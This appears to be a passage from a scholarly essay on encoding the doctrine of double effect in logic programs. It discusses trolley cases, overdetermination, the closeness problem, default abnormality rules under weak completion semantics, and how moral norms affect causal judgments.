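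Their simulations give each death a utility of −1 and set the threshold at 0.5. If each death counts once and the action is compared with doing nothing, killing one person to save two has a net utility of 1, which exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 2, killing one to save two would be impermissible, but killing one to save five would still be permissible. The threshold is a general moral input of the sort the weak claim allows, but the trolley's movements don't determine it.

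HERA's programmer lists the agent's intentions, while Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program derives them. Their program includes an obligation to save the two people on the track. If the agent knows what situation it is in and believes it has this obligation, the program derives that the agent intends to save them. The obligation is still an input, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred the agent to derive it from more basic premises.

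Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that one can't infer intentions from utilities alone. Most people would value winning a million dollars very highly but don't intend to win it, because they don't expect to be able to. They also describe two self-driving cars with the same utilities and available actions. Each has to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Only the other car complies with double effect. A causal model of the road would be identical for both cars, so this is a clear counterexample to the second premise if "causal model" means a model of the outside world. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify a system's compliance unless it reveals its intentions and prohibitions.

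Berreby and colleagues count an event as intended if and only if the agent uses it as a means, so they don't need separate information about intentions. Their rules cover four combinations of good and harm, because an agent can do good by causing something desirable or preventing something undesirable, and can do harm by causing something undesirable or preventing something desirable. However, the car that likes killing dogs would pass this test, because the dog's death isn't a means to anything.

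A different risk of listing intentions by hand is that a programmer who relies on intuition about what was intended may also be entering a moral verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe in which people were more likely to call a result intentional if they disapproved of it. In its example, someone diverts a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Readers may feel that this person intended the workman's death, but that a bystander who diverts the trolley to save five people did not, even though the causal structure is the same in both cases.

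Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also state that their version covers triple effect, which they take to allow harm as a means as long as the agent doesn't explicitly intend it. In their simulations, the push fails only the condition about means. Dropping that condition, the obvious way to cover triple effect, would therefore permit the push, which Kamm's doctrine is supposed to forbid.

### When either of two bodies would do

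Suppose five people are on the track and two heavy men, A and B, are roped together on the footbridge. If Ian pushes them, both fall and the trolley hits them at the same moment. Either body alone would stop the trolley.

    hit_a if push.
    hit_b if push.
    stopped if hit_a.
    stopped if hit_b.
    saved if stopped.

If the computer blocks `hit_a`, the trolley still hits B and stops, so `saved` remains true. The same happens if it blocks `hit_b`. Neither collision is a but-for cause of the rescue, so the simple test treats both as side effects. It forbids Ian from pushing one man but permits him to push two. HERA's fifth condition doesn't help, because five lives saved still outweigh two lost.

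This is a case of overdetermination, in which the effect has more causes than it needs. Pereira and Saptawijaya discuss a similar case in which two allied countries, *a* and *b*, carry out a terror bombing together. In their program, killings by either country are enough to cause terror, so they use a joint antecedent: "Had neither *a* nor *b* killed civilians, the war would not have ended." This counterfactual is true, so double effect forbids the bombing. They justify the joint antecedent by treating the bombing as the joint action of a single agent. The same fix works in the footbridge case, since the five would have died if the trolley had hit neither man.

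The programmer still has to choose which harms to join. Joining all of them can wrongly include side effects. If the falling men also crush a cyclist, then "Had the trolley hit neither man and the cyclist survived, the five would have died" is also true, but the cyclist's death did nothing to stop the trolley. A natural remedy is to use only the smallest sets of harms whose joint absence would undo the good. The harms to the two men form such a set, and the cyclist's death doesn't belong to one.

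Even this test fails if the backup cause is harmless. Suppose Ian pushes only one man, and an automatic brake engages just as the trolley hits him. The man's body or the brake alone would have stopped the trolley. His body did help to stop it, but no set of harms passes the test, because the brake would have saved the five anyway.

### Causes that were not necessary

The best-known way to handle such cases, from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, keeps the counterfactual test but allows some other variables to be held fixed at chosen values. If the brake stays off, for example, the rescue does depend on the collision. Sarmiento and colleagues reject this approach in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* because it relies on situations that contradict the model's rules, and because its versions differ on what may be held fixed.

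They use a test that Richard Wright, a scholar of tort law, proposed for deciding whether someone's conduct caused an injury. An event is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that actually held, which gives the test its name, NESS. The set containing only the collision with A was sufficient to stop the trolley, and it would not have been sufficient without that collision. So the collision with A was a cause, and so was the collision with B. The man and the brake both count as causes too.

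To find the causes of a condition, Sarmiento and colleagues first look for a smallest set of facts sufficient for it. For each fact in the set, they go back to the event that last made it true. If other conditions triggered that event automatically, they look for the causes of those conditions in turn, until they reach an agent's choice or the initial situation. They prove that, for formulas in a standard form, their answer set program finds exactly the causes that the definition specifies.

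The main example has two factories that discharge waste into the lake that supplies a village. One makes loudspeakers and the other makes life-saving medicines, and the medicine factory's treatment plant is broken. Either discharge alone would leave the village without drinking water. If both factories discharge at once, both are causes, although under a but-for test neither would be. If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, it is the only cause, because the lake is already too polluted for the second discharge to change anything.

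The definition needs an extension to handle rescues. If a fact never changes, the definition traces it to the initial situation. The people on the track are alive at the start, so the definition would attribute their survival to that initial fact and not to the push. Sarmiento and colleagues plan to add a relation of prevention. Until then, a programmer can use "the trolley has stopped" as the good result, because it is false at the start and becomes true.

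A broader definition of cause also makes more harms count as means. Suppose Hank's side track ends in buffers, and a man is leaning against them. The trolley hits both at the same moment, and either alone would stop it. The man's death looks like a side effect if Hank was relying on the buffers, but like a means if he distrusted them and was counting on the man's body. The causal rules are the same in both cases, so no definition of causation can separate them without information about what Hank intended. A but-for test permits both diversions, and a test that treats every NESS cause of the good as a means forbids both.

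### Was it the death that stopped the trolley?

A further problem arises even when the agent's plan is fully known. A heavy man stops a trolley by being in its way, and it would stop just the same if he miraculously survived. Consider this program for the footbridge:

    hit if push.
    dies if hit.
    stopped if hit.
    saved if stopped.

The test's verdict on the same push depends on which event the programmer names as the harm. If the programmer names `dies`, blocking it leaves `saved` true, so the death is a side effect and the test permits the push. If the programmer names `hit`, the test forbids the push.

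Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Philippa Foot raised it with the example of a man stuck in the mouth of a cave. The people trapped behind him will drown unless they blast him out with dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to claim that they meant only to blow him to pieces and not to kill him, but she admitted that it is hard to say where to draw the line. In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) applied the same reasoning to the terror bomber. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) summarises his argument that the bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over, so the plan would still succeed if they then came back to life.

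Some published programs avoid the problem because of the variables they use. Pereira and Saptawijaya's loop program has no variable for the man's death and treats `hit` as the harm. In their terror-bombing program, the killings cause the terror directly, with no separate step for how things look to the enemy. Berreby and colleagues use a single event, `crash`, which both kills people and stops the train. Splitting it into an impact and a death would remove the link that makes the push impermissible.

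The problem appears in HERA's published model of an overloaded boat. Lindner and colleagues report that double effect permits throwing the biggest person into the sea. In their story he would have drowned anyway, which makes the verdict easier to accept. But suppose he had a one-man raft and would have survived the sinking. The boat stays afloat because it loses his weight, so his death still isn't a but-for cause of anyone's survival. The crew intends only to save the others, and three lives outweigh one, so HERA's conditions would still permit throwing him overboard.

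Tests that remove the person do better here. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord count one effect as a means to another if the second would not occur without the people and things involved in the first. Removing the man from the track removes both his impact and his death, so the test counts the harm as a means whichever of the two the programmer names as the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition far from perfect. For example, if the first effect is "the bat hits the window", the test removes the window as well as the bat, so the window can't break.

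### Replies to the closeness problem

The traditional reply is that an agent who intends something also intends whatever is close enough to it, but "close enough" is hard to define. Counting every effect that is certain to follow would erase the distinction between means and side effects, because every effect in these programs is certain. For example, the tactical bomber intends to drop the bombs, and the civilians' deaths are certain to follow, so those deaths would count as a means.

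Looser definitions can also forbid too much. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) considers someone who can stop an unjust attacker only by using a flame-thrower at close range. If the terror bomber intends to kill as a means of making civilians appear dead, this defender may also intend to kill as a means of incapacitating the attacker. Yet followers of Aquinas regard the attacker's death as an unintended side effect.

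The problem can also arise within a single event. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, someone agrees to break into a zoo at night and kill the first mammal in sight, which turns out to be the zookeeper. The killer claims to have intended to kill a mammal and not a human. A programmer can block this excuse by not using two variables for one killing, since no intervention could change one without the other. This doesn't solve the trolley case, where the impact and the death are separate events.

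Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to do without closeness. In this version, the doctrine counts against deliberately involving people in something for one's own purposes when their involvement harms them, whether or not the harm itself is useful. Part of the wrong is presuming that the victims are available for one's use. A program could implement this by checking for an event that involves the victim, serves the goal and leads to the harm. In the footbridge program, `hit` meets all three conditions. The definition arguably also covers the signalman, who dies because he stays at a lever that the agent needs him to hold, so perhaps the Dresden test correctly counted him as a means.

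Fischer and colleagues object that Quinn's definition includes too much. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out while they are in the library, so he lies to Sam to get him to leave for a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes, and Sam died as a result, but Jack did not aim at anything like Sam's death. One could require the harm to come from the exact aspect of the victim's involvement that served the agent's purpose. That would exclude Jack, who needed Sam only to be out of the library. But it would arguably also exclude the terror bomber, who needed the civilians only to seem dead, so the problem of closeness would return.

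In the programs described here, a programmer could handle Jack's case more simply by limiting Quinn's test to foreseen harms. The agent knows every rule, so the test would include the trolley death and leave out an accident that Jack could not have predicted. Fischer and colleagues also consider a version limited to foreseen harms, but they argue that Quinn's reading of the doctrine is morally implausible in any case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a concern with the example of a soldier who dives onto a grenade to shield others. He uses his own body as a means, so his act falls into Quinn's more suspect category, although double effect is supposed to explain why he may do it. However, Quinn's version doesn't rule out such harm, but requires a larger benefit to justify it.

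Delaney defends the doctrine in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* by examining how far the ordinary concept of intention supports applying it consistently. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, also tries to answer the objection, but acknowledges that a criterion of closeness is hard to find. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* combines two existing versions of the objection into a dilemma and argues that the problem remains unsolved. A programmer can't wait for this debate to be settled, because the test can't run until a harm is named. The programmer has to make a moral decision about whether to name the man's death, the impact or the use of his body, and the equations for the trolley are the same in each case.

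## The rule that permits good actions when nothing abnormal is known

The program also needs a rule that determines what Hank may do, given who dies and whether each death served as a means. According to the third premise, one general rule with stated exceptions is enough.

The Dresden group's candidate rule permits an action that does something good if nothing abnormal is known about the action. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues list the rule among the open questions at the end of their 2018 paper. In a talk on this ongoing work, Deckert and colleagues name only one abnormality, a direct intentional kill.

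### One clause for one switch

The permission rule in the 2018 program is much narrower. With its states put into words, it reads:

    permissible(change) if
        prefer(change, donothing)
        and causes(change,
              [trolley on segment 2, segment 0 clear,
               switch to side, two people on segment 1,
               segment 2 clear],
              no deaths)
        and not ab_permissible(change).

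Here `change` is the name of Hank's action, not a variable that could stand for any action. The second condition lists, item by item, the final state of the imagined run with an empty side track, including exactly two people on the main track. If a programmer restores Foot's original five, the final state no longer matches the condition, and the program leaves it unknown whether Hank may change the switch. The programmer would have to rewrite the moral rule just because the number of people had changed.

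The preference rule is more general. It prefers one action to another if the first isn't abnormal and leads to at least one fewer death. In the footbridge case, the programmer enters the throw as an intentional direct kill, which makes it abnormal, so the program doesn't prefer it to doing nothing. But the program has no permission clause for throwing, so `permissible(throwdown)` is unknown, not false. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues infer "not permissible" from "not preferred" in their prose, not in the program.

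The preference rule also mistakenly compares every state that an action leads to, including the early ones. Doing nothing starts with no deaths and changing the switch ends with one, so the rule ranks doing nothing above changing the switch as well as below it. The draft book *The Weak Completion Semantics* corrects this by comparing only states in which no further move is possible.

The book covers three more trolley cases and has separate permission clauses for double and triple effect, but both clauses still apply only to `change`. Nobody seems to have published a working version of the general rule since. Steffen Hölldobler, who led the development of the semantics, died in 2023. *In Memory of Steffen Hölldobler* (Bhadra and Furbach, 2024) lists ethical decision-making among the applications of the semantics but gives no details.

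### The general rule on the three cases

With the exception from the talk, the general rule is short:

    permissible(A) if good(A) and not ab(A).
    ab(A) if false.
    ab(A) if direct_kill(A).

`A` stands for any action, and `direct_kill` is short for a direct intentional killing. The second line is the assumption that nothing is abnormal. Defining "good" is a separate problem, so for now an action counts as good if it leaves fewer people dead than doing nothing would.

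For the bystander and loop cases, the programmer adds the fact `good(change)` and the assumption `direct_kill(change) if false`. For the footbridge, the programmer adds the facts `good(throw)` and `direct_kill(throw)`. Under weak completion, the computer then works as follows:

| Round | Changing the switch (bystander, loop) | Throwing the man (footbridge) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `good` is true, `direct_kill` is false | `good` and `direct_kill` are true |
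| 2 | `ab` is false | `ab` is true |
| 3 | `permissible` is true | `permissible` is false |

One advantage of the general rule over the 2018 program is that `good(throw)` stays true while `permissible(throw)` is false, which is closer to what most opponents of the throw believe. The 2018 program blocks the throw by not ranking it as preferable, as if it saved no lives on balance.

These are the verdicts of triple effect, as the Dresden group understands that doctrine. A programmer can get the other two sets of verdicts by changing only the exceptions:

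| Exceptions | Bystander | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Direct intentional killing | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Direct intentional killing, and harm used as a means | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The first row matches the utilitarian verdicts and the last row matches double effect. One rule fits three doctrines, which is some evidence for the third premise. But the rule fits them because nearly all the moral content is in the exceptions and the definition of "good".

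The rule also has trouble with doing nothing. In English it gives only a sufficient condition for permission, but weak completion turns "if" into "if and only if", so an action that does no good isn't permissible. Here an action does good only if it leaves fewer people dead than doing nothing would, which rules out doing nothing itself. If the programmer encodes this as `good(donothing) if false`, Ian may neither throw the man nor refrain from throwing him. In the bystander case, the same line leaves changing the switch as Hank's only permissible option, which in effect makes it a duty. Yet only some of the people Thomson asked thought that Foot's driver must turn the trolley.

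Adding `permissible(donothing)` as a fact would also allow a bystander to walk past a child drowning in a paddling pool, even if the bystander could easily pull the child out. A rule for permission apparently needs another rule that specifies when helping is required, and the Dresden group's sentence doesn't include one.

### Why "not abnormal" and not "normal"

The condition could have been positive, using `normal(A)` instead of `not ab(A)`. In discussing the trolley's own moves, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues explain why they avoid this, and their reason applies equally to permission.

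Suppose a program contains the fact `normal(throw)`, and the programmer later realises that throwing the man kills him. Adding `normal(throw) if false` has no effect, because weak completion joins the two lines with "or", and "true or false" is true. The programmer has to delete the old fact. If the program instead contains `ab(throw) if false`, the programmer can add `ab(throw)` as a fact. "False or true" is also true, so the new line overrides the old one without the programmer having to delete it.

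A programmer could also write `normal(A) if not direct_kill(A)`, but would then have to add any second exception inside that rule, whereas with `ab` each exception has its own line.

Under weak completion, however, the assumption `ab(A) if false` makes `ab(A)` false only while the program contains no other line for `ab(A)`. Once the programmer adds the exception for direct killing, the condition for `ab(A)` becomes "false or `direct_kill(A)`", which always has the same value as `direct_kill(A)`. If nothing settles whether changing the switch is a direct killing, `ab(change)` is unknown, and so is Hank's permission. A programmer who adds the exception with only the footbridge in mind will therefore withdraw the permission the program used to grant in the bystander case.

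Dietz Saldanha and colleagues avoid this in their loop program by adding the assumption that changing the switch is not an intentional direct kill. A single line, `direct_kill(A) if false`, would make the same assumption for every action. But if someone later writes a rule for `direct_kill`, that line stops working too, and the programmer needs new assumptions about the new rule's conditions.

### A man who may already be dead

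Suppose the heavy man next to Ian is lying motionless on the footbridge, and Ian can't tell whether he is alive. His body would stop the trolley either way. If he is alive, throwing him down is a direct killing, but if he died an hour ago, it kills nobody. The throw counts as good in both cases, because at most one person dies instead of two. The programmer writes

    direct_kill(throw) if alive.

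and has no information about `alive`.

Under ordinary default negation, `alive` is false because nothing shows it to be true, so the program treats the man as dead. The throw is then not a direct killing, nothing is abnormal, and Ian may go ahead. Under weak completion, `alive` is unknown, so `direct_kill`, `ab` and `permissible` are unknown as well.

Schlipf (1992), in *Formalizing a logic for logic programming*, points out that inferring falsehood from a failure to prove truth is not logically sound. The inference works well for a railway timetable, where we can assume an unlisted train doesn't run because the timetable is meant to be complete, but Ian has no complete list of facts about the man.

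Default negation also makes the verdict depend on how the programmer words the rule. If the rule is `direct_kill(throw) if not dead`, the throw is forbidden, because `not dead` holds whenever the program can't show that the man is dead. Weak completion leaves the verdict unknown with either wording.

"Nothing abnormal is known" and "it is known that nothing is abnormal" are different conditions, and Ian's situation meets only the first. The rule as the Dresden group words it uses the first condition, so it would permit the throw. But the group's own semantics permits an action only when the second condition holds, so it doesn't implement the rule as worded unless the programmer adds something.

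The semantics is designed to behave this way. Bhadra and Furbach show how it reproduces the cautious answers in the library experiment. A closed library is an abnormality, and because nobody has said whether the library is open, it remains unknown whether the woman will study there. The same feature of the semantics prevents the program from deriving that Ian is permitted to act.

### Ignoring exceptions that nobody has raised

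Members of the group had already met the same difficulty with birds. In *Contextual Reasoning*, Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and Pereira (2017) consider a program for the statement "Usually birds can fly, but kiwis and penguins cannot". Given only that Jerry is a bird, it doesn't follow under weak completion that Jerry flies, because nobody has ruled out that Jerry is a kiwi or a penguin. They doubt that people check every exception, since at least 40 species of bird can't fly. They think people ignore exceptions they have no reason to think about.

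Their solution is an operator called `ctxt`, short for "context". `ctxt(L)` is true if L is true, and false if L is false or unknown. In the permission rule, the programmer would write:

    ab(A) if ctxt(direct_kill(A)).

When `direct_kill` is unknown, `ab` is now false, so the rule permits Ian to throw the motionless man, as it does under default negation. A programmer can use `ctxt` for some exceptions and not others, which gives more control than a semantics that treats all unknowns alike.

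The argument about birds probably doesn't justify using `ctxt` here. Someone who says that Jerry can fly hasn't thought of kiwis, but Ian has thought that the man might be alive, and whether he is alive is the main thing Ian wants to know. If people ignore only the exceptions they are unaware of, this exception should still count.

The operator also changes how the computation runs, because a later round can now reverse a truth value from an earlier one. Suppose the man is plainly alive, so that `direct_kill(throw)` is a fact:

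| Round | `direct_kill(throw)` | `ab(throw)` | `permissible(throw)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | Unknown |
| 2 | True | True | True |
| 3 | True | True | False |

In the first round, the computer makes `ab` false because `direct_kill` was still unknown when the round began. In the second, it corrects `ab` but grants permission using the old value. It withdraws the permission in the third. A robot that acted after the second round would throw a man off a bridge, even though the final answer is correct.

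Some programs with `ctxt` never settle. For example, the rule `p if ctxt(not p)` makes `p` alternate between false and true forever. The 2017 paper proves that a program reaches a unique answer in finitely many rounds if no statement depends on itself. The permission rule meets this condition as long as the programmer doesn't define an abnormality in terms of permission.

Without `ctxt`, the verdict under weak completion is "unknown", so the programmer must still choose what Ian does by default as the trolley approaches. Under a cautious default, Ian may act only if `permissible` is true, so he must stand still. Under a permissive default, he may act unless `permissible` is false, so he may throw the man.

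The postponement can still be useful, because abduction can find a condition under which the throw would be permissible. In this program the condition is `alive if false`, which means that `alive` is assumed to be false, so Ian should check for a pulse if he has a few seconds.

### Forbidding unless cleared

The opposite policy treats an action as forbidden until something shows that it is acceptable:

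    permissible(A) if good(A) and cleared(A).

Statements of double effect often list conditions that an action must satisfy to be permissible. Berreby and colleagues require four, and HERA uses five.

If every fact is known, a programmer can make the two policies give the same verdicts by writing the lists so that an action meets all the conditions for clearance exactly when no exception applies to it. The standard trolley cases stipulate every relevant fact, so they can't show which policy is better.

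The two policies do give different answers in the case of the motionless man. If the throw is permitted only with proof that he is dead, Ian may not go ahead, and two people will die even if the man was already dead. Under the permissive policy, Ian might kill a living man. Given the same causal model, someone who believes that killing is much worse than letting die will prefer the first risk, while someone who only counts deaths will prefer the second, since the throw kills at most one person and saves two.

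A prohibitive policy is hard to apply to everything. A care robot would need clearance to hand someone a cup of tea, including proof that nobody had poisoned it. A mixed policy seems more sensible, and the general rule can express one as an exception. Under default negation, the programmer could write:

    ab(A) if could_kill(A) and not cleared(A).
    cleared(throw) if dead.
    could_kill(throw).

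Passing the tea is permissible because nothing in the program implies that it could kill. Throwing the man is forbidden until something shows that he is dead. The first line is the kind of general moral input that the weak claim allows, since it covers many actions without naming any. But someone has to decide how likely a death must be before `could_kill` applies, and if the programmer overlooks an action's danger, the action is permitted by default.

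### Prima facie duties

The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the best-known account of duties with exceptions in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed duties to keep promises, make amends, show gratitude, be just, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning it settles what one should do unless a conflicting duty outweighs it.

Ross's view of duty looks much like a default rule, and a programmer could write "keep promises unless something is abnormal" in the same form as the permission rule. But under the permission rule, any exception makes an action impermissible, so a direct killing rules out the throw whether it would save two people or two million. For Ross, duties have weights that depend on the circumstances. He thought the duty not to harm was generally stricter than the duty to help, but did not always override it.

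A programmer could imitate this by giving the exception an exception of its own:

    ab(A) if direct_kill(A) and not averts_catastrophe(A).

This requires another rule for how many deaths count as a catastrophe, and other conflicts between duties would need similar rules. Ross denied that any general ranking could settle such conflicts and left them to judgment case by case. If he is right, the third premise is false. A programmer could still write down the right verdict for each case after judging it, but no list of exceptions would produce those verdicts in advance. A defender of the premise can reply that people who judge well must be responding to something, and that a long enough list might capture it. One or two exceptions are enough to fit the three trolley cases, so we can't use those cases to decide between these views.

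Ross's duties also keep some of their force even when another duty outweighs them. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend to help the victims of an accident has acted rightly, but ought to make it up to the friend. In a logic program, a blocked rule has no further effect unless the programmer adds a separate rule for what the agent then owes. When Hank changes the switch, the program derives `permissible(change)`, and it would derive the same conclusion if the side track were empty.

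## What counts as abnormal

In the permission rule, `ab` stands for anything that blocks a permission. But "abnormal" can mean at least four different things:

- *A disturbance in the causal process.* The switch is broken, so pulling it doesn't move the rails.
- *A statistical rarity.* Hardly anyone ever diverts a runaway trolley.
- *A breach of a norm.* The railway forbids members of the public to touch its switches.
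- *A moral reason that defeats permission.* Throwing the man off the footbridge would kill him intentionally and directly.

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) find a similar variety in causal models, where "normal" can refer to moral obligations, social conventions, what is typical of a kind of thing, or statistics. People easily shift from one meaning to another. Halpern and Hitchcock's later paper, *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), gives the example of schools that forced left-handed pupils to write with their right hands, apparently because most people do.

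In the permission rule, `ab` should cover only moral reasons that defeat permission. If it meant "rare", Hank would not be permitted to divert the trolley, because few people have ever diverted one. If it meant "against some norm", the railway's ban on touching switches would be enough to forbid him from saving the two people on the track.

If "abnormal" has its moral meaning, however, the rule becomes "An action is permissible if it does something good and no moral reason defeats its permission", which is true but almost empty. The rule has content only once the programmer lists exceptions that a computer can check without already knowing the verdict, such as "direct intentional killing".

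### Three predicates in the Dresden program

The program of Dietz Saldanha and colleagues has three abnormality predicates:

| Predicate | What it blocks | What the program says about it |
|---|---|---|
| `ab` | A move by the trolley | Running downhill and killing are assumed normal |
| `ab_prefer` | Preferring one action to another | An intentional direct kill is abnormal |
| `ab_permissible` | Permission to change the switch | Changing the switch is assumed normal |

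The first predicate is purely physical. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues mention a broken switch as something that could make a trolley's move abnormal, but they don't model it. `ab_prefer` contains the program's moral content. `ab_permissible` is a place to add more moral content, but no rule in the program can make it true.

Keeping the predicates separate matters. Suppose a programmer used a single `ab` throughout and added `ab(kill)` to record that killing is wrong. The trolley's `kill` move would then be abnormal, so the rule that derives what happens next would no longer apply to it. If Hank did nothing, the trolley would reach the two people, but the program would derive no deaths.

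### Where the predicate came from

Abnormality predicates began as a way to handle exceptions in common-sense reasoning. In 1980, Raymond Reiter published a logic of default rules such as "if Tweety is a bird, and nothing known rules out that it flies, conclude that it flies". John McCarthy later wrote the exception into the rule itself, so that a bird flies unless it is abnormal. The reasoner assumes as little abnormality as the facts allow. McCarthy also tied each abnormality to an "aspect", so a penguin can be abnormal as a flier but normal in other ways.

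Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen brought the abnormality predicate into the study of human reasoning. They read a conditional as a licence for inference. In the library experiment, one can infer that the woman will study late if she has an essay to write and nothing abnormal is going on. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues took their abnormality predicates from this work.

In the library example, the predicate blocks a conclusion about what will happen, whereas in the permission rule it blocks a conclusion about what someone may do. The computer processes both the same way, so a programmer who confuses them gets no error message.

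### The circularity objection

A programmer could easily keep physical and moral abnormality apart if causation itself had nothing to do with morality. The circularity objection denies that it does:

1. Whether an action is permissible depends partly on what it causes.
2. People's judgments about what caused an outcome depend partly on which behaviour broke a norm.
3. A definition of cause should match those judgments, so it needs a ranking of situations from more to less normal.
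4. The ranking includes moral norms, among them norms about the action in question.
5. The programmer therefore has to know whether the action is permissible before the computer can work out what it causes.

Unlike a flat ban on lying, the doctrine of double effect makes permissibility depend on causes, because it forbids an action if the harm brings about the good.

The best-known evidence that norms affect causal judgments comes from an experiment in Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). In their story, the receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice, both groups take the receptionist's pens. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take one, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message.

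Professor Smith and the administrative assistant made the same causal contribution, since a pen would have been left if either had not taken one. Each participant rated one of two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) report an average rating of 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for "The administrative assistant caused the problem."

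Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 and got average ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The gap remained, but participants were now neutral about the professor on average. In a version of the story where professors were also allowed to take pens, the ratings were 3.0 for the professor and 3.53 for the assistant.

Hitchcock and Knobe explain the effect by proposing that when something abnormal happens, people imagine how things would have gone if something more normal had happened instead. People therefore imagine the professor leaving the pen on the desk, but not the assistant doing so.

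Another explanation is that "caused the problem" is partly a way of saying "is to blame for the problem". Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, tested this with a version of the story that says both people went to look for a pen but not that either took one. They recruited 126 people and excluded 55 who failed a comprehension check. The rest rated two statements:

| Statement | Professor not allowed to take pens | Professor allowed to take pens |
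|---|---|---|
| Professor Smith caused the problem | 5.32 | 3.70 |
| Professor Smith took a pen | 5.82 | 5.97 |

Taking something is also a way of causing something to happen, but here the norm made no significant difference. As Schwenkler and Sievers acknowledge, the two statements aren't fully comparable, because the shortage depended on two people and taking a pen depended on only one. In further experiments with other verbs, they found that the norm effect was often absent and appeared only with verbs that were themselves negative.

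The dispute continues. *Causation and norms of proper functioning* describes evidence that moral violations affect causal judgments about people but not about inanimate objects. This would make sense if "cause" sometimes means "is morally responsible for". If so, the second premise of the objection is partly about the English word "cause". The trolley programs mostly describe events with more specific verbs, such as `hit` and `push`.

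### Same equations, different causes

*Graded Causation and Defaults* also argues for a normality ranking without relying on the pen example. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start a fire. Now suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in it anyway, and the intended victim survives.

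    fire if lightning.
    fire if match.

    survives if no_poison.
    survives if antidote.

The two programs have the same form, and all four conditions hold. Yet the lightning seems to be a cause of the fire, while most people would deny that the antidote was a cause of the victim's survival. No definition that uses only the equations can give different answers in the two cases.

The Halpern–Pearl definition of cause tests whether the effect would not have occurred in some alternative situation. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) added normality to this definition, so that an alternative counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. *Graded Causation and Defaults* develops this idea.

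The alternative that makes the lightning a cause contains neither lightning nor a match. It counts because it is more normal than what happened. The alternative for the antidote contains poison and no antidote. It is less normal than what happened in one way and more normal in another, so neither ranks above the other. This alternative therefore doesn't count, and the antidote is not a cause.

A ranking can also represent disagreements about omissions. Suppose a homeowner goes away in hot weather, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and the flowers die. Some philosophers say the neighbour's failure to water them caused their death and others deny it, although they agree about all the physical facts. On one view, the answer depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water them, for example because of a promise.

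This view is awkward for a programmer in the bystander case. Whether Hank would cause two deaths by doing nothing would depend on whether he was supposed to change the switch, which is close to what the programmer wanted the computer to work out.

### The circle on the footbridge

None of the four encodings described earlier uses a normality ranking. Suppose a programmer added one to a footbridge program, in order to test whether the trolley's collision with the heavy man caused the rescue. In the relevant alternative, Ian doesn't throw the man, there is no collision, and the two people die. Whether this alternative counts depends on how normal it is for Ian to throw the man:

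| The programmer's assumption | Does the alternative count? | Did the collision cause the rescue? | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian ought not to throw him | Yes | Yes | Forbids the throw |
| Ian ought to throw him | No | No | Doesn't forbid the throw |

In another alternative, Ian throws the man and the trolley somehow misses him. This breaks the program's rules, so the alternative ranks as less normal than what happened and is excluded.

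Each assumption therefore leads to a verdict that agrees with it, as with the two houses that each burn because the other does. If a programmer tried to be neutral by ranking the throw and doing nothing as equally normal, because both are permissible, the alternative would count. The collision would then be a cause of the rescue, and double effect would forbid the throw after all.

### Leaving norms out of causation

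The simplest reply is to use plain counterfactuals and no ranking. Pereira and Saptawijaya do this. Their test is only whether the good outcome would have failed to occur without the harm, and the causal rules determine the answer. They nevertheless remark that judgments of morality and normality tend to go together, and that normality connects morality with judgments of cause and blame.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* supports this reply in one respect. In its framework, the equations alone determine which counterfactuals are true, and the ranking affects only which of them matter for judgments of causation. A programmer who works directly with counterfactuals therefore doesn't need the ranking, and can reject the third premise, that a definition of cause should match people's judgments, for this purpose.

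In *Norms in Actual Causation*, McDonald defends a similar separation in philosophy, arguing that one thing causes another only relative to a set of alternatives. The professor's action caused the shortage relative to alternatives in which the professor leaves the pen, and the assistant's action caused it relative to alternatives in which the assistant does. Norms influence which alternatives people have in mind, but both causal relations hold regardless. Rosenberg and Glymour also complain, in their book review *Joseph Y. Halpern, Actual Causality*, that Halpern's discussion of normality compromises the basic counterfactual idea.

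The drawback is that plain counterfactuals can't single out one cause among many. By that test, the assistant is as much a cause of the shortage as the professor, and the oxygen in the air is as much a cause of a fire as the match. This would be a serious defect in a program that assigns blame after an accident, but it matters less for testing double effect, where the programmer has already specified the harm and the good and only needs to know how they are connected.

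The but-for test also fails to distinguish the lightning from the antidote, because it counts neither as a cause. A more detailed model can fix this without a ranking:

    survives if no_poison.
    survives if neutralised.
    neutralised if poison and antidote.

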